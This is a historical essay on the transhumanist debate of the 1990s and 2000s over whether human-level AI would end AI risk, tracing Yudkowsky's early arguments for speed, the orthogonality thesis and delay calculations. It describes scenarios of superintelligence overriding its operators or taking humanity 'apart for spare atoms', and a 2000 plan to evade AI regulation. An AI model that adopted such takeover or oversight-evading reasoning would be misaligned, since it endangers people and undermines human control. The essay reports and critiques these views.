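# Would reaching human-level AI end the worry about AI risk? The transhumanist debate of the 2000s and what followed

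## The claim, the arguments for it and the people who debated it

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a loose community of futurists argued, mostly by email, about what would follow if someone built a machine as intelligent as a human. One position was that once human-level AI existed, there would be little left to fear. The machine would soon surpass its makers, it would be benevolent, and it would then deal with disease, ageing, war and anything else that threatened people, so the goal was to build it as soon as possible. This is a summary of the position. People argued for one part of it or another, and only their own texts can show whether anyone held all of it.

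The opposite fear is much older. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces it from the golem stories of Jewish mysticism to *R.U.R.*, the 1921 Czech play that introduced the word "robot" and in which a robot workforce destroys its creators. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who took part in the debate.

The phrase "strong AI" has two meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the thesis that a computer running the right program really has a mind and understands things as people do. Futurists use it for a machine with general intellectual ability at or above the human level, whatever goes on inside it. From here on, this report uses the futurists' meaning, because the hopes and fears in this debate depend on what such a machine could do. A computer that could plan better than any general and argue better than any lawyer would count as strong AI even if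 it had no experiences at all. Bostrom also sets aside whether a machine can think and asks when computers will match people at general reasoning. A superintelligence is an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field.

### Transhumanism, immortalism and the Singularity

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the basic limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in 1957, and the philosopher Max More later gave it its modern definition. Bostrom traces the outlook to the Enlightenment and describes its programme as making enhancements safely available to everyone. Some of the proposed technologies are modest, such as drugs that improve memory, but two of the radical ones matter for the argument about AI. Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler set out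 in a 1986 book, would build objects by placing atoms, and could in principle repair diseased tissue or quickly produce vast arsenals. Uploading would move a person into a computer by scanning the brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons and running it as software.

An immortalist is someone who holds that ending death from ageing is possible and urgent. Most immortalists meant something more modest than never dying. In the Immortality Institute's essay collection *The Scientific Conquest of Death* (2004), the biologist Michael Rose defines ageing as a persistent decline in rates of survival or reproduction even under excellent conditions, and biological immortality as the absence of that decline. An immortal in this sense can still drown or burn. His example is the hydra, a small freshwater animal. In one long laboratory study, hydras still died, but their risk of death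 did not rise with age. Some immortalists put their hope in biomedicine and some in nanotechnology or uploading. Others relied on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, which Robert Ettinger had proposed in 1962.

"Singularity" has a longer and vaguer history. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of technological change approaching some "essential singularity", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a more specific idea, a machine that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention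 that people need ever make. Bostrom's quotation of Good ends there, but Good's sentence adds the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

In this debate, the Singularity means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history that people expected to follow. According to Bostrom, some transhumanists in 2005 thought a Singularity was likely, while others thought that progress in AI would probably never bring any very sudden change.

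In 2000, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to create it. The term had earlier covered anyone who believed in the concept. An accelerationist is someone who wants advanced AI as soon as possible. Nobody discussed here called themselves an accelerationist in 2000, but later writers use the label for convenience.

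### What the claim needs in order to hold

"Little left to fear" has to cover the AI itself and every other danger besides. That takes three conditions.

The AI must have good aims, meaning that it works toward outcomes people would be glad to have. Much of the debate was over whether intelligence leads to such aims. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, builders have to give the AI good aims themselves. Yudkowsky called an AI deliberately designed to benefit humans "Friendly AI". An off switch is not an obvious fallback, because a machine much cleverer than its operators may well outwit them, as Good warned in 1970.

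The AI must also keep those aims as it grows. Many people in the debate expected the first strong AI to come from a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself. Each redesign could change its aims. If each one carried an independent one per cent risk of corrupting them (an invented figure), the chance that the original aims survived a hundred redesigns would be 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent. A real system would have to do much better than that, and it might, because a capable AI with good aims would have its own reasons to protect them.

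Last, the AI must be able to remove the other dangers. A single human-level AI with excellent intentions is roughly one more capable and well-meaning person, and the world still has epidemics and wars despite having many such people. So the claim implicitly depends on either Good's further step, from a machine that equals people to one that far exceeds them, or very large numbers of machines working very fast. The help must also come before one of the other dangers causes a catastrophe.

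The claim fails if any one of these conditions fails. An AI with bad aims, or with good aims that decay, is a new danger, and its power makes things worse. An AI that is good and stays good but cannot do enough threatens nobody, but it leaves people with the fears they already had. Someone who gives each condition a 90 per cent chance, assuming the others hold, should give the whole claim 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. Those may be good odds for an ordinary venture, but they are hardly a reason to stop worrying about AI risk.

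### Five arguments

Supporters offered five main arguments, for the claim itself or for acting as if it were true.

- The convergence argument: a sufficiently intelligent mind will find out what is right and do it.
- The race argument: AI must come quickly, because another technology may destroy us first. Molecular nanotechnology was an obvious candidate.
- The delay argument: every year without advanced AI costs lives that it could have saved.
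- The upbringing argument: an AI will grow slowly enough for its builders to teach it good values and to correct it along the way.
- The merger argument: humans will join with the machines, through implants or uploading, so there will be no separate AI to fear.

The convergence, upbringing and merger arguments are reasons to expect AI to turn out well, while the race and delay arguments are reasons to hurry, which a person can accept even if they think AI is dangerous. In 1988, for example, the roboticist Hans Moravec treated AI as a threat to human existence but still thought that people might need to rush towards it for protection against other threats.

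### Where people argued

The oldest of the meeting places was the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. More and a colleague who wrote as Tom Morrow had started *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute, using a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. More's version of transhumanism promoted "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism" and at first had a clear libertarian flavour. The Institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks the list may have mattered more, because many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He names the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student, among its more thoughtful regulars. He also says the quality of postings varied a great deal across the transhumanist lists. The Institute closed in 2006.

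Yudkowsky thought the Extropians talked too much and did too little. In April 1999, aged nineteen, he announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, restricted membership to people who could offer time, brains, influence or money, and remarked that the existing supply was "rather oversupplied with brains relative to money". He described the members' aim as reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible". He ruled out discussion of whether a given future is desirable in principle, and allowed only brief mentions of philosophy, ethics and morality.

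This is about as close as any institution of the period came to claiming that getting there is the whole task, and it falls well short of saying that nothing can go wrong. The rule only restricted topics of discussion. Yudkowsky called the excluded questions "entirely legitimate" and sent them back to the Extropians, and a member could still cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action. But the charter does show that the forum was set up for people who had already decided whether to want the Singularity. Yudkowsky's essays of 1996 to 2000 give the reasons.

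SL4 followed within a year. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the most startling level in Yudkowsky's ranking of future technologies by how far they exceed what a person is used to. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on a public wiki, dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. That July, Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the list and the institute developed together. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced subjects over repeating the basics. It was the most specialised of the forums, and the one where AI safety was a standing topic.

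The World Transhumanist Association was a membership organization with a much broader purpose. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded it in early 1998, partly to free transhumanism from what some critics saw as its cultishness. It published an online scholarly journal, a declaration and a long FAQ, which more than fifty people commented on in draft. Bostrom reports that it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by 2005.

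Those members had varied political views, which suggests that the movement had no single political line. In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) gave the results of membership polls from 2003 and 2005. Between 22 and 23 per cent counted as libertarians of some kind and 14 to 17 per cent as socialists, while 12 to 15 per cent said they were not political. James Hughes, the association's executive director, was rebutting a charge that it was a socialist organisation, but he printed the full breakdown.

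Not all transhumanists expected a smooth transition, either. In a survey that the association released in January 2008, almost a third of respondents predicted that emerging technologies would cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds (2008), in a hostile commentary titled *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, took this to mean that a large minority was happy to promote technologies that it expected to do great harm. That reading depends heavily on the word "cataclysmic", and a respondent who expected the upheaval to end well might also have ticked the box. Either way, the result is surprising if transhumanists thought they had nothing to fear.

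The Immortality Institute became interested in AI through its concern with death and ageing. It was an online organisation built around discussion forums, and its stated mission was to conquer "the blight of involuntary death". Its 2004 book grew out of those forums, and the editors told readers in the introduction that there was no time to waste. Most of the science chapters concern biology and medicine, but the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil contributed essays on leaving the biological body behind. Since January 2011 the institute has also used the name LongeCity because, according to the directory entry *Longecity.org*, the word "immortality" put off academics and the public.

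These groups overlapped heavily, so adding up their memberships would count many people several times. The Extropy Institute was an affiliate of the World Transhumanist Association, and More was an honorary vice-chair of the association. When the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued with Yudkowsky in June 2006 about training an AI by supervised learning and reinforcement, he sent his message, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), to SL4, the association's list, the Extropians' chat list and a list for AI researchers.

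### What survives of the debate

The written record is patchy. The Extropians list was at first open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to outsiders. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, quotes another subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, as saying that nobody had archived the early days, and reacts with horror at the loss of five years of posts. Later collectors said instead that an early archive exists but that subscribers had agreed to keep it private. Public collections are fullest from 1998 onwards. The Singularitarian list's record is also incomplete, because its charter asked members to treat every message as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it public. Little evidence is therefore publicly available of what people said about AI in 1994, or in private in 1999.

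Much of the narrative history comes from participants writing afterwards. Bostrom, for example, was describing a movement he had helped to organise. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir written by a subscriber more than twenty years later, says that a major topic on SL4 was whether artificial general intelligence (another name for strong AI) was "default safe or dangerous", and that Yudkowsky argued it was dangerous. This is probably right for most of the list's life, but it may be wrong for the beginning, because Timelines spreads Yudkowsky's change of mind over 2000 to 2003. The subscriber also admits to being unsure which of the well-known people were on which list.

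Timelines appears to give the wrong month for the start of the Singularitarian list. It has 11 March 1999, and the charter gives "Sunday, March 11th", but that day was a Thursday. The covering announcement, sent on 5 April, gives the launch date as 11 April, which was a Sunday, so Timelines seems to have repeated a mistake in the charter.

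## 1996 to 2000: the case for reaching AI as fast as possible

The people who argued for speed in the late 1990s had already read that AI might kill everyone. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He asked whether people could avoid it and, if not, whether they could steer events so as to survive. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as a possible outcome.

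Hans Moravec was closer to accepting such an outcome. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected intelligent machines to surpass people and take over from them, and he thought of these machines as the children of our minds. Parents expect their children to outlive them, so on this view the takeover looks more like succession than defeat. Someone could agree with all of Moravec's forecasts and still reject this judgement about what counts as a loss.

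Yudkowsky (1998) recalls in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list message, that he borrowed a book by Vinge from the library, read one sentence about history reaching a point where extrapolation breaks down, and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, at seventeen, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". Over the next three years he worked out two separate reasons for hurrying to build AI, the convergence argument and the race argument.

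### The convergence argument, step by step

Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay in *Sites* on 18 November 1996. He described it as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and it included what he called the "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" It was interim because he did not claim to know what life was for, and thought people should work towards the Singularity until something smarter found out.

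Yudkowsky gave his reasoning two weeks later, in reply to a subscriber who doubted that the meaning of life could be the same for everyone, since the meaning of a chicken's life is different for the person who eats it. He argued that most goals serve other goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch, so if a tissue is within reach, the reason for crossing the room disappears. The chain of reasons usually ends in something that evolution or upbringing put there, which has a cause but no justification. He defined the meaning of life as a goal that justifies itself. Since such a goal would not depend on any other goal, he thought it would not depend on who was looking for it either.

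Any mind that questions all its goals would form this concept. If it could not yet find the answer it would adopt the interim goal of finding it, and then act on what it found. He concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off". ("Powers" was his word for superintelligences, from one of Vinge's novels.)

More than a decade later he set out the same argument in order to take it apart. Combining the messages of the 1990s with this reconstruction, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives five steps:

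1. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or none is.
2. If none is, no choice is right or wrong, so this possibility gives no reason against any plan.
3. If some are, people have failed to work out which in 2,500 years of philosophy, and a superintelligence could succeed.
4. Once it knows which outcomes are better, it will bring them about.
5. So the right thing to do is to build one.

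The second step, the only mathematical one, compares the expected values of two actions. Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let V(A) and V(B) be the values of the two actions if so. If nothing matters, both actions are worth zero. The expected value of the first action is therefore p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0, which exceeds that of the second by p × (V(A) − V(B)). As long as p is above zero, changing it affects the size of this difference but not its sign. Someone who thinks life is 90 per cent likely to be meaningless should therefore make the same choices as someone who thinks it is 10 per cent likely. Yudkowsky (1998) used this reasoning in *Singularity Analysis*. He gave a moderate probability to a superintelligence concluding that all goals have zero value and becoming inactive, but said he did not worry about this possibility because it cancels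 out of any calculation about where to put one's effort.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only removes the case in which all outcomes are equally good. Yudkowsky later noted that it would work just as well if every outcome were worth 100. It doesn't show which outcomes are better when their values differ, and the argument's first step leaves out a possibility.

Suppose that suffering matters a great deal to people, but nothing in logic or physics obliges a different kind of mind to care about it. Outcomes then differ enormously by the standards people use, so this case does not cancel out. But a superintelligence could understand those standards perfectly and ignore them. In the reconstruction, the younger Yudkowsky replies to anyone who says that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity that they must mean one of two things. Either wiping out humanity is right, and they should not object,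 or nothing is right, and they have no grounds to object. A critic who holds the left-out view can reject both options, because on that view wiping out humanity would be wrong and the machine would do it anyway.

The important step is therefore the fourth, that knowing what is good has to move a mind to do it, whatever the mind was like before. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had thought of "should" as a sort of pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out a "should" would be bound by it. This led him to assume also, without thinking to state it, that a logic able to compel any mind would be what people mean by "right".

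Yudkowsky's reasoning in the old messages was a little better than his later essay suggests. In December 1996 he wrote that whether the Powers would be ethical depended on whether such a meaning could override their built-in goals. So he saw that they might know what was right and not do it, even if he missed the assumption about what "right" means. He warned in the later essay that he was working from memory and could not bear to reread his old writing, which may explain the difference.

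### Why he thought good goals would win

By 1998 Yudkowsky had an argument for the fourth step. An AI that repeatedly redesigned itself would start with some goals it could justify and some that were arbitrary. He thought that at each redesign, everything else the machine knew would support the justified goals but not the arbitrary ones, and an arbitrary goal that faded in even one redesign would be lost for good. "Truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies," he wrote, "and questions of morality are questions of truth."

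He gave an 85 per cent chance that there is some point beyond which the logical goals are certain to win, at least for the sort of self-improving AI that people could design. He thought they were nearly certain to win in practice even if no such point exists. As evidence, he pointed mostly to people, saying that slightly more intelligent humans have a long tradition of replacing the goals evolution gave them with goals of their own.

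Yudkowsky saw a hundred redesigns as a hundred chances to correct bad aims, whereas most people would see a hundred chances for good aims to go bad. Which view is right depends on how the machine judges a proposed redesign. If it judges by which goals are best justified, the arbitrary ones may well fade. But a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no obvious reason to use that test. It would judge a new version of itself by how many paperclips that version would make, and a version without that goal would do badly. The human evidence doesn't settle the question either, because a person who overrides one evolved drive is usually acting on another, such as sympathy or pride.

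The convergence argument also implied that if a superintelligence will find the right goals by itself, a programmer who fixes its goals in advance can only get in the way. In 1996 Yudkowsky had warned that building in anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, could backfire badly. The 1998 essay lists sixteen ways in which humans and superintelligences might end up living in the same world or leaving one another alone. The last, "weird motivations", covers superintelligences whose goals are essentially arbitrary, perhaps because humans programmed them in. Yudkowsky rated it "very slightly plausible" and told readers that trying to program in goals was incredibly dangerous and that nobody must do it. Within a few years he was arguing that builders had to design the goals.

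He was also impatient with fears he thought unimaginative. When a subscriber wrote in December 1996 that a machine with an IQ of 1,600 might start Armageddon just to end the annoyance of dealing with people, Yudkowsky (1996) answered in *SI* with a passage that gives the dimensions of Heaven in miles and compares its walls with the Great Wall of China. The joke is fair, because irritation is a human trait and there is no reason to expect it to grow with intelligence. He took longer to see that the same objection applies to kindness.

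### Ethical, but perhaps not kind

In 1996 Yudkowsky had put "ethical" and "won't knock us off" in the same sentence. In a September 1998 message he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". Earlier he had assumed that a superintelligence would destroy people only if they threatened it. Now he thought it might do so simply for efficiency. He also admitted that he had got large parts of "Staring into the Singularity" wrong, and that his philosophy had matched his wishes suspiciously well.

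*Singularity Analysis*, from the same year, reduces humanity's prospects to three questions: whether superintelligences still need matter and energy, whether they value humans, and, if so, whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they need our atoms and do not value us, Yudkowsky wrote, "we're dead". If they need our atoms and do value us, we either become like them or stay human for ever, whichever takes fewer resources. If they value us, we become superintelligences whether we like it or not, unless they are unwilling to use force, in which case we live in simulated worlds until we grow up. If they neither need our atoms nor value us, they probably either give us all the computing capacity we want, to encourage further Singularities, or leave us alone. He said that there were excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, that the arguments changed monthly, and that he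 had no idea of the answers.

By the autumn of 1998, the most energetic advocate of reaching AI as fast as possible did not believe that there would be nothing to fear once it arrived. He still believed that a superintelligence would do the right thing, but he had stopped believing that he knew what the right thing was, and it might not include people.

Yudkowsky believed that the danger made no difference to what anyone should do. He wrote that his commitment to the Singularity was hardly affected by whether the probabilities that life has meaning, that human life has meaning, and that we survive were 0 per cent or 90 per cent. He argued that every earlier generation had died and that humanity was certain to be gone in a billion years. Sooner or later some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and he saw nothing to gain by delaying that choice.

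That last step is weak on its own. An outcome that is certain within a billion years can still be worth avoiding this century, just as people who will eventually die still have reason to look before crossing the road. A later generation might also know more about how to choose well. To argue for "as soon as possible" and not just "sooner or later", he needed a reason why waiting was dangerous.

### The race against nanotechnology

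*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a long strategy document published on 1 January 2000, defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. It defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. Yudkowsky added that a war with billions of deaths would count as at least a partial failure. He thought AI was the best candidate for bringing about success and molecular nanotechnology was the most likely cause of failure. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

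He explained his fear of nanotechnology in an appendix on what he called navigation, the art of choosing between possible futures. He expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses as fast as they could, keep the technology from everyone else, and immediately use it for blackmail or attack. He also expected individuals to try to steal it. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limits that helped explain why the Cold War never became a nuclear war, and that nanoweapons lacked those limits. He admitted that he could not picture the descent into chaos in any detail, but he predicted that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened.

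The dates are in what Yudkowsky called "CRNS time", for "current rate, no Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if work on it continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on the list had arrived to help. In the appendix he put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. For nanotechnology he first gave an even chance by 2012, a 65 per cent chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015, and a 95 per cent chance between 2002 and 2020. After some reported breakthroughs and large announced investments, he moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier.

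Left alone, then, AI would lose the race by about ten years. But he thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, whereas uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up. He therefore wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, and he stressed that 2010 was a deadline and not the most likely date. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced the plan the same day but gave only 2010, assuming that work would begin soon.

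Yudkowsky planned to gain ten years by creating an industry. Volunteers would write the core of an AI as open-source software, as they had with the operating system Linux. The first product would be a modest tool to help programmers find bugs and write code more cheaply. If it saved money, companies would adopt and improve it, and their improvements would be used in the next stage. Eventually a nonprofit institute would run the final program on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky estimated that the project would need about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to keep going for three years. He dropped much of this plan within months. Once the Singularity Institute existed, he added a note saying that a private team might build the AI with fewer resources and that an industry might be unnecessary.

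The appendix has a method that could have dealt with a hostile superintelligence. The method is to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. For the other action, the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. He does not finish the calculation, but if every other outcome counts as zero, the second action is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good.

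"The Singularity" is a single entry here, with a single value. The method would also allow splitting it into a Singularity that people survive and one that they do not, then asking how each action affects the balance between the two. Yudkowsky came close to this in the appendix, where he considered people who would rather the first superhuman mind were an uploaded human than an AI. He doubted that a mind's origins would matter once it had grown up. But he granted for the sake of argument that minds which began as humans might be "nicer", and replied that people who believed this should still not sabotage AI, because infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and war more likely.

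A few pages later he made it a general rule. He wrote that life as we know it ends "either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds", and that making the second outcome more likely than the first has to come before choosing among versions of either. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," he wrote about what kind of Singularity we get. Under this rule, a superintelligence that killed everyone would be in the same group as one that cured everyone, and trying to get one rather than the other would have to wait.

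### Five years of careful work

An example with invented figures shows when it makes sense not to be picky. Suppose that other technologies carry a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and that builders could either finish an AI now or spend five more years trying to make it benign. The chance of getting through the five years is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86 per cent. However much the extra work improves the chance that the AI is benign, that chance has to be multiplied by 86 per cent.

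| What the five years of work achieve | Good outcome if they build now | Good outcome if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| They raise the chance of a benign AI from 50% to 80% | 50% | 69% |
| Nothing: the chance is 95% whatever anyone does | 95% | 82% |
| Nothing: the chance is 50% whatever anyone does | 50% | 43% |

In the first row, waiting is clearly better. In the second, which is the convergence argument in its confident 1996 form, waiting is a mistake because it means five years of danger for no benefit. The third row is closer to Yudkowsky's position in 1998, when he no longer thought a good outcome was nearly certain but still thought it depended on facts about morality that no programmer could change. Hurrying is the better choice in that row too. So his case for speed held even if the odds were poor, as long as effort could not improve them.

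A small effect is enough to reverse the answer. With a 3 per cent yearly risk, five years of work are worth the delay if they raise the chance of a benign AI from 50 per cent to anything above about 58 per cent. If the chance is already above 86 per cent, no amount of work can make up for the five-year delay.

The yearly risk also matters, and Yudkowsky's own estimate of it was much higher than 3 per cent. Moving his first set of dates for nanotechnology two years earlier, to match his revised midpoint, and assuming that its arrival means catastrophe gives roughly a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe before 2005 and a 50 per cent chance before 2010. A team with an AI ready in 2005 that chose to wait until 2010 would have about a 60 per cent chance of reaching 2010 without one. Even if the extra work raised the odds of a benign AI from 50 to 80 per cent, the overall chance of a benign AI would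 be about 48 per cent, slightly worse than going ahead at once. On his dates, hurrying was therefore defensible even for someone who thought that careful work would help a great deal.

The dates turned out to be wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), about a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, holds this against him, quoting him as once saying that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The plan is more cautious than the quotation. In it, Yudkowsky gave ranges and said it was equally possible that both technologies would develop at a more relaxed pace. But his 95 per cent range ended in 2020, and nanotechnology of the kind he feared had not arrived by then. Someone who had followed the plan successfully would have taken an enormous risk with AI to escape a danger that was not coming on that schedule. The same argument could still be made about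 another dangerous technology, but the error shows how much it depends on forecasting when that technology will arrive.

### A danger seen and accepted

On the same day as the plan, Yudkowsky published a statement of what supporters of the Singularity believed. The surviving copy dates from April 2001, and its remarks about Friendly AI were probably added later, so not all of it is reliable evidence of what the statement said in January 2000. But the passages about danger agree with his messages dated 1996 and 1998.

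Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, held out the hope of what he called Apotheosis, endless growth in mind and life for every human being, but said it might be unattainable. He thought the most common way for it to fail was that superintelligences would have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, "so we get broken up into spare atoms". He added that perhaps the superintelligences would then be right and humans wrong, and humans enhanced enough to understand the issues would agree with them and commit suicide.

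Yudkowsky went further and imagined knowing for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, himself included. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought it might still be a goal for all of humanity to share. He considered dying in the creation of something better less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. This is close to Moravec's idea of succession, but Moravec's heirs are recognisably our children, while Yudkowsky's would be better than us by a standard that no human had yet discovered. People would have to trust that the standard existed.

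He did not think extinction likely enough to dwell on, and most of the document consists of reasons to go ahead. One was that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could only affect which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because an intelligence can have a conscience and "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive". This again relies on the convergence argument. A superintelligence with arbitrary goals would not be blind, but it could still destroy anyone in its way.

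Another reason for speed was that people would die during any delay. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that postponing the Singularity would condemn many people now living to death from old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them alive. At that rate, a five-year delay would lose about 270 million lives, if AI would have saved them all. That is a terrible number, but it is under 5 per cent of the six billion people alive in 2000. In the first row of the table, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome for everyone by 19 percentage points. If we count only people alive in 2000 and assume that a good outcome saves everyone who lives to see it, building at once saves 3 billion people on average and waiting saves about 3.9 billion. The deaths are a strong reason not to waste time, but they do not outweigh the benefit of precautions that work.

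Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was very dangerous, but he had four reasons for speeding up AI instead of trying to slow nanotechnology down. First, he wrote that for everyone who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably someone who felt the opposite, and he had seen arguments that AI would inevitably exterminate humanity. If each side tried to suppress the other's technology, both would lose to people with less foresight. Second, he thought a ban in the democracies would give rogue states and terrorists the lead. Third, he thought regulation of nanotechnology would soon spread to AI. Fourth, he did not trust people, himself included, to know which technologies the future could do without. He made an exception for measures against the spread of dangerous technologies that already existed, such as nuclear weapons.

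The humility of that last reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If he cannot presume to know which technologies to restrain, he is also poorly placed to know which one to rush, especially one he thinks might kill everybody. He would presumably reply that restraint involves coercion and building does not, but people who die because of someone else's machine have not agreed to it either.

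The plan is hardest to defend on consent. Yudkowsky insisted that supporters of the Singularity be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, so anyone who expected it to exterminate humanity had to expect to die too. That rules out a selfish gamble, but it doesn't give the rest of humanity a say. In the plan, he described the easiest and safest path as one where politicians did not interfere, owners of supercomputers either believed in the project or chose to ignore it, and hardly anyone outside a technology-loving minority heard about it. He thought this path was probably unavailable because the idea would get out whatever he did. He said supporters should oppose any government attempt to regulate AI and be ready to evade the rules if they passed.

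He did not want anyone to hide the dangers from readers who reached the detailed documents. He wrote in the same plan that it would be unethical to let people grow attached to the hope of Apotheosis and then use that attachment to persuade them that there were no risks. But he thought it might sometimes be wise to tone down introductory material to avoid causing panic.

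## 2000 to 2005: immortalists, accelerationists and the charge of complacency

Yudkowsky had used the number of people who die each day as one of several reasons for haste, but for immortalists it was the main reason. In the Immortality Institute's 2004 book, the Cambridge ageing theorist Aubrey de Grey estimated that for every day sooner that researchers develop effective treatments for ageing, about 100,000 more people will have the chance to live indefinitely.

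The estimate depends on who lives long enough to receive the first treatments. De Grey expected these to repair seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage and give middle-aged people another 20 to 50 years of healthy life. During that time researchers would develop a second round of treatments, then a third, so most people who received the first round would live to receive the others. He compared this to a rocket reaching escape velocity. People only five or ten years older would miss the first round, and cryonics would be their only remaining chance of living past 150. Bringing the treatments forward by a day would let one more day's worth of people receive them in time, whether they arrive in 2030 or 2060.

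De Grey was talking about medical research. His argument applies to AI only if AI would find the cure sooner and would not kill the patients first, and his own essay gives immortalists reason to take the second condition seriously. He expected people with a life expectancy of 5,000 years to become extremely cautious, perhaps even outlawing driving, because they would lose so much more in a fatal accident. He also wanted to try new treatments on tens of thousands of monkeys and apes. These animals age at least twice as fast as humans, so unforeseen side effects would show up in them first, but nothing could provide the same early warning for a superintelligence.

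Immortalists also did not have to look to AI for help. In the same book, the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas put his hopes in tiny robots that would clean and repair cells, and he thought people could probably start building them within 10 to 20 years. The robots would be products of molecular nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky wanted AI to be developed before that technology.

### Deaths from waiting and deaths from haste

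If advanced AI would either kill everyone or end all deaths from the day it arrived, the delay argument becomes a comparison of expected deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths among them. That is as many as would die in roughly 16 months of delay, and ten points would mean as many deaths as about 13 years of delay.

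By this count, a year of extra safety work is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. That threshold is easy to meet if the risk is large and researchers know how to reduce it.

The sum overstates the case for haste, because even a very good AI would not prevent every death at once. If it prevented only deaths from ageing, which de Grey put at 100,000 a day, one percentage point of risk would equal about 27 months of delay. The sum also treats a death at 85 and a death at 5 as equal losses. That is reasonable if success would give both people the same very long future. If success would add only a few years, extinction is much worse than delay, because it would take about 40 years from the average person, while most people who die in any given year had far fewer left.

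So by the delay argument, which Max More restated in January 2026, caution does a fairly modest amount of harm. The argument also covers only people who are already alive.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

The estimated loss from delay grows enormously once future people count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with what looks like an extreme case for speed. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it therefore means the loss of more than 10¹³ possible lives. Simulated people need fewer resources, and counting them raises the figure to about 10²⁹ lives a second. By comparison, about two people die on Earth each second.

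Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should make safety "priority number one, two, three and four", although it might seem to follow that speeding up technology should come first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause would last years or decades. If the resources will be usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of them, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk that nobody ever uses them. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

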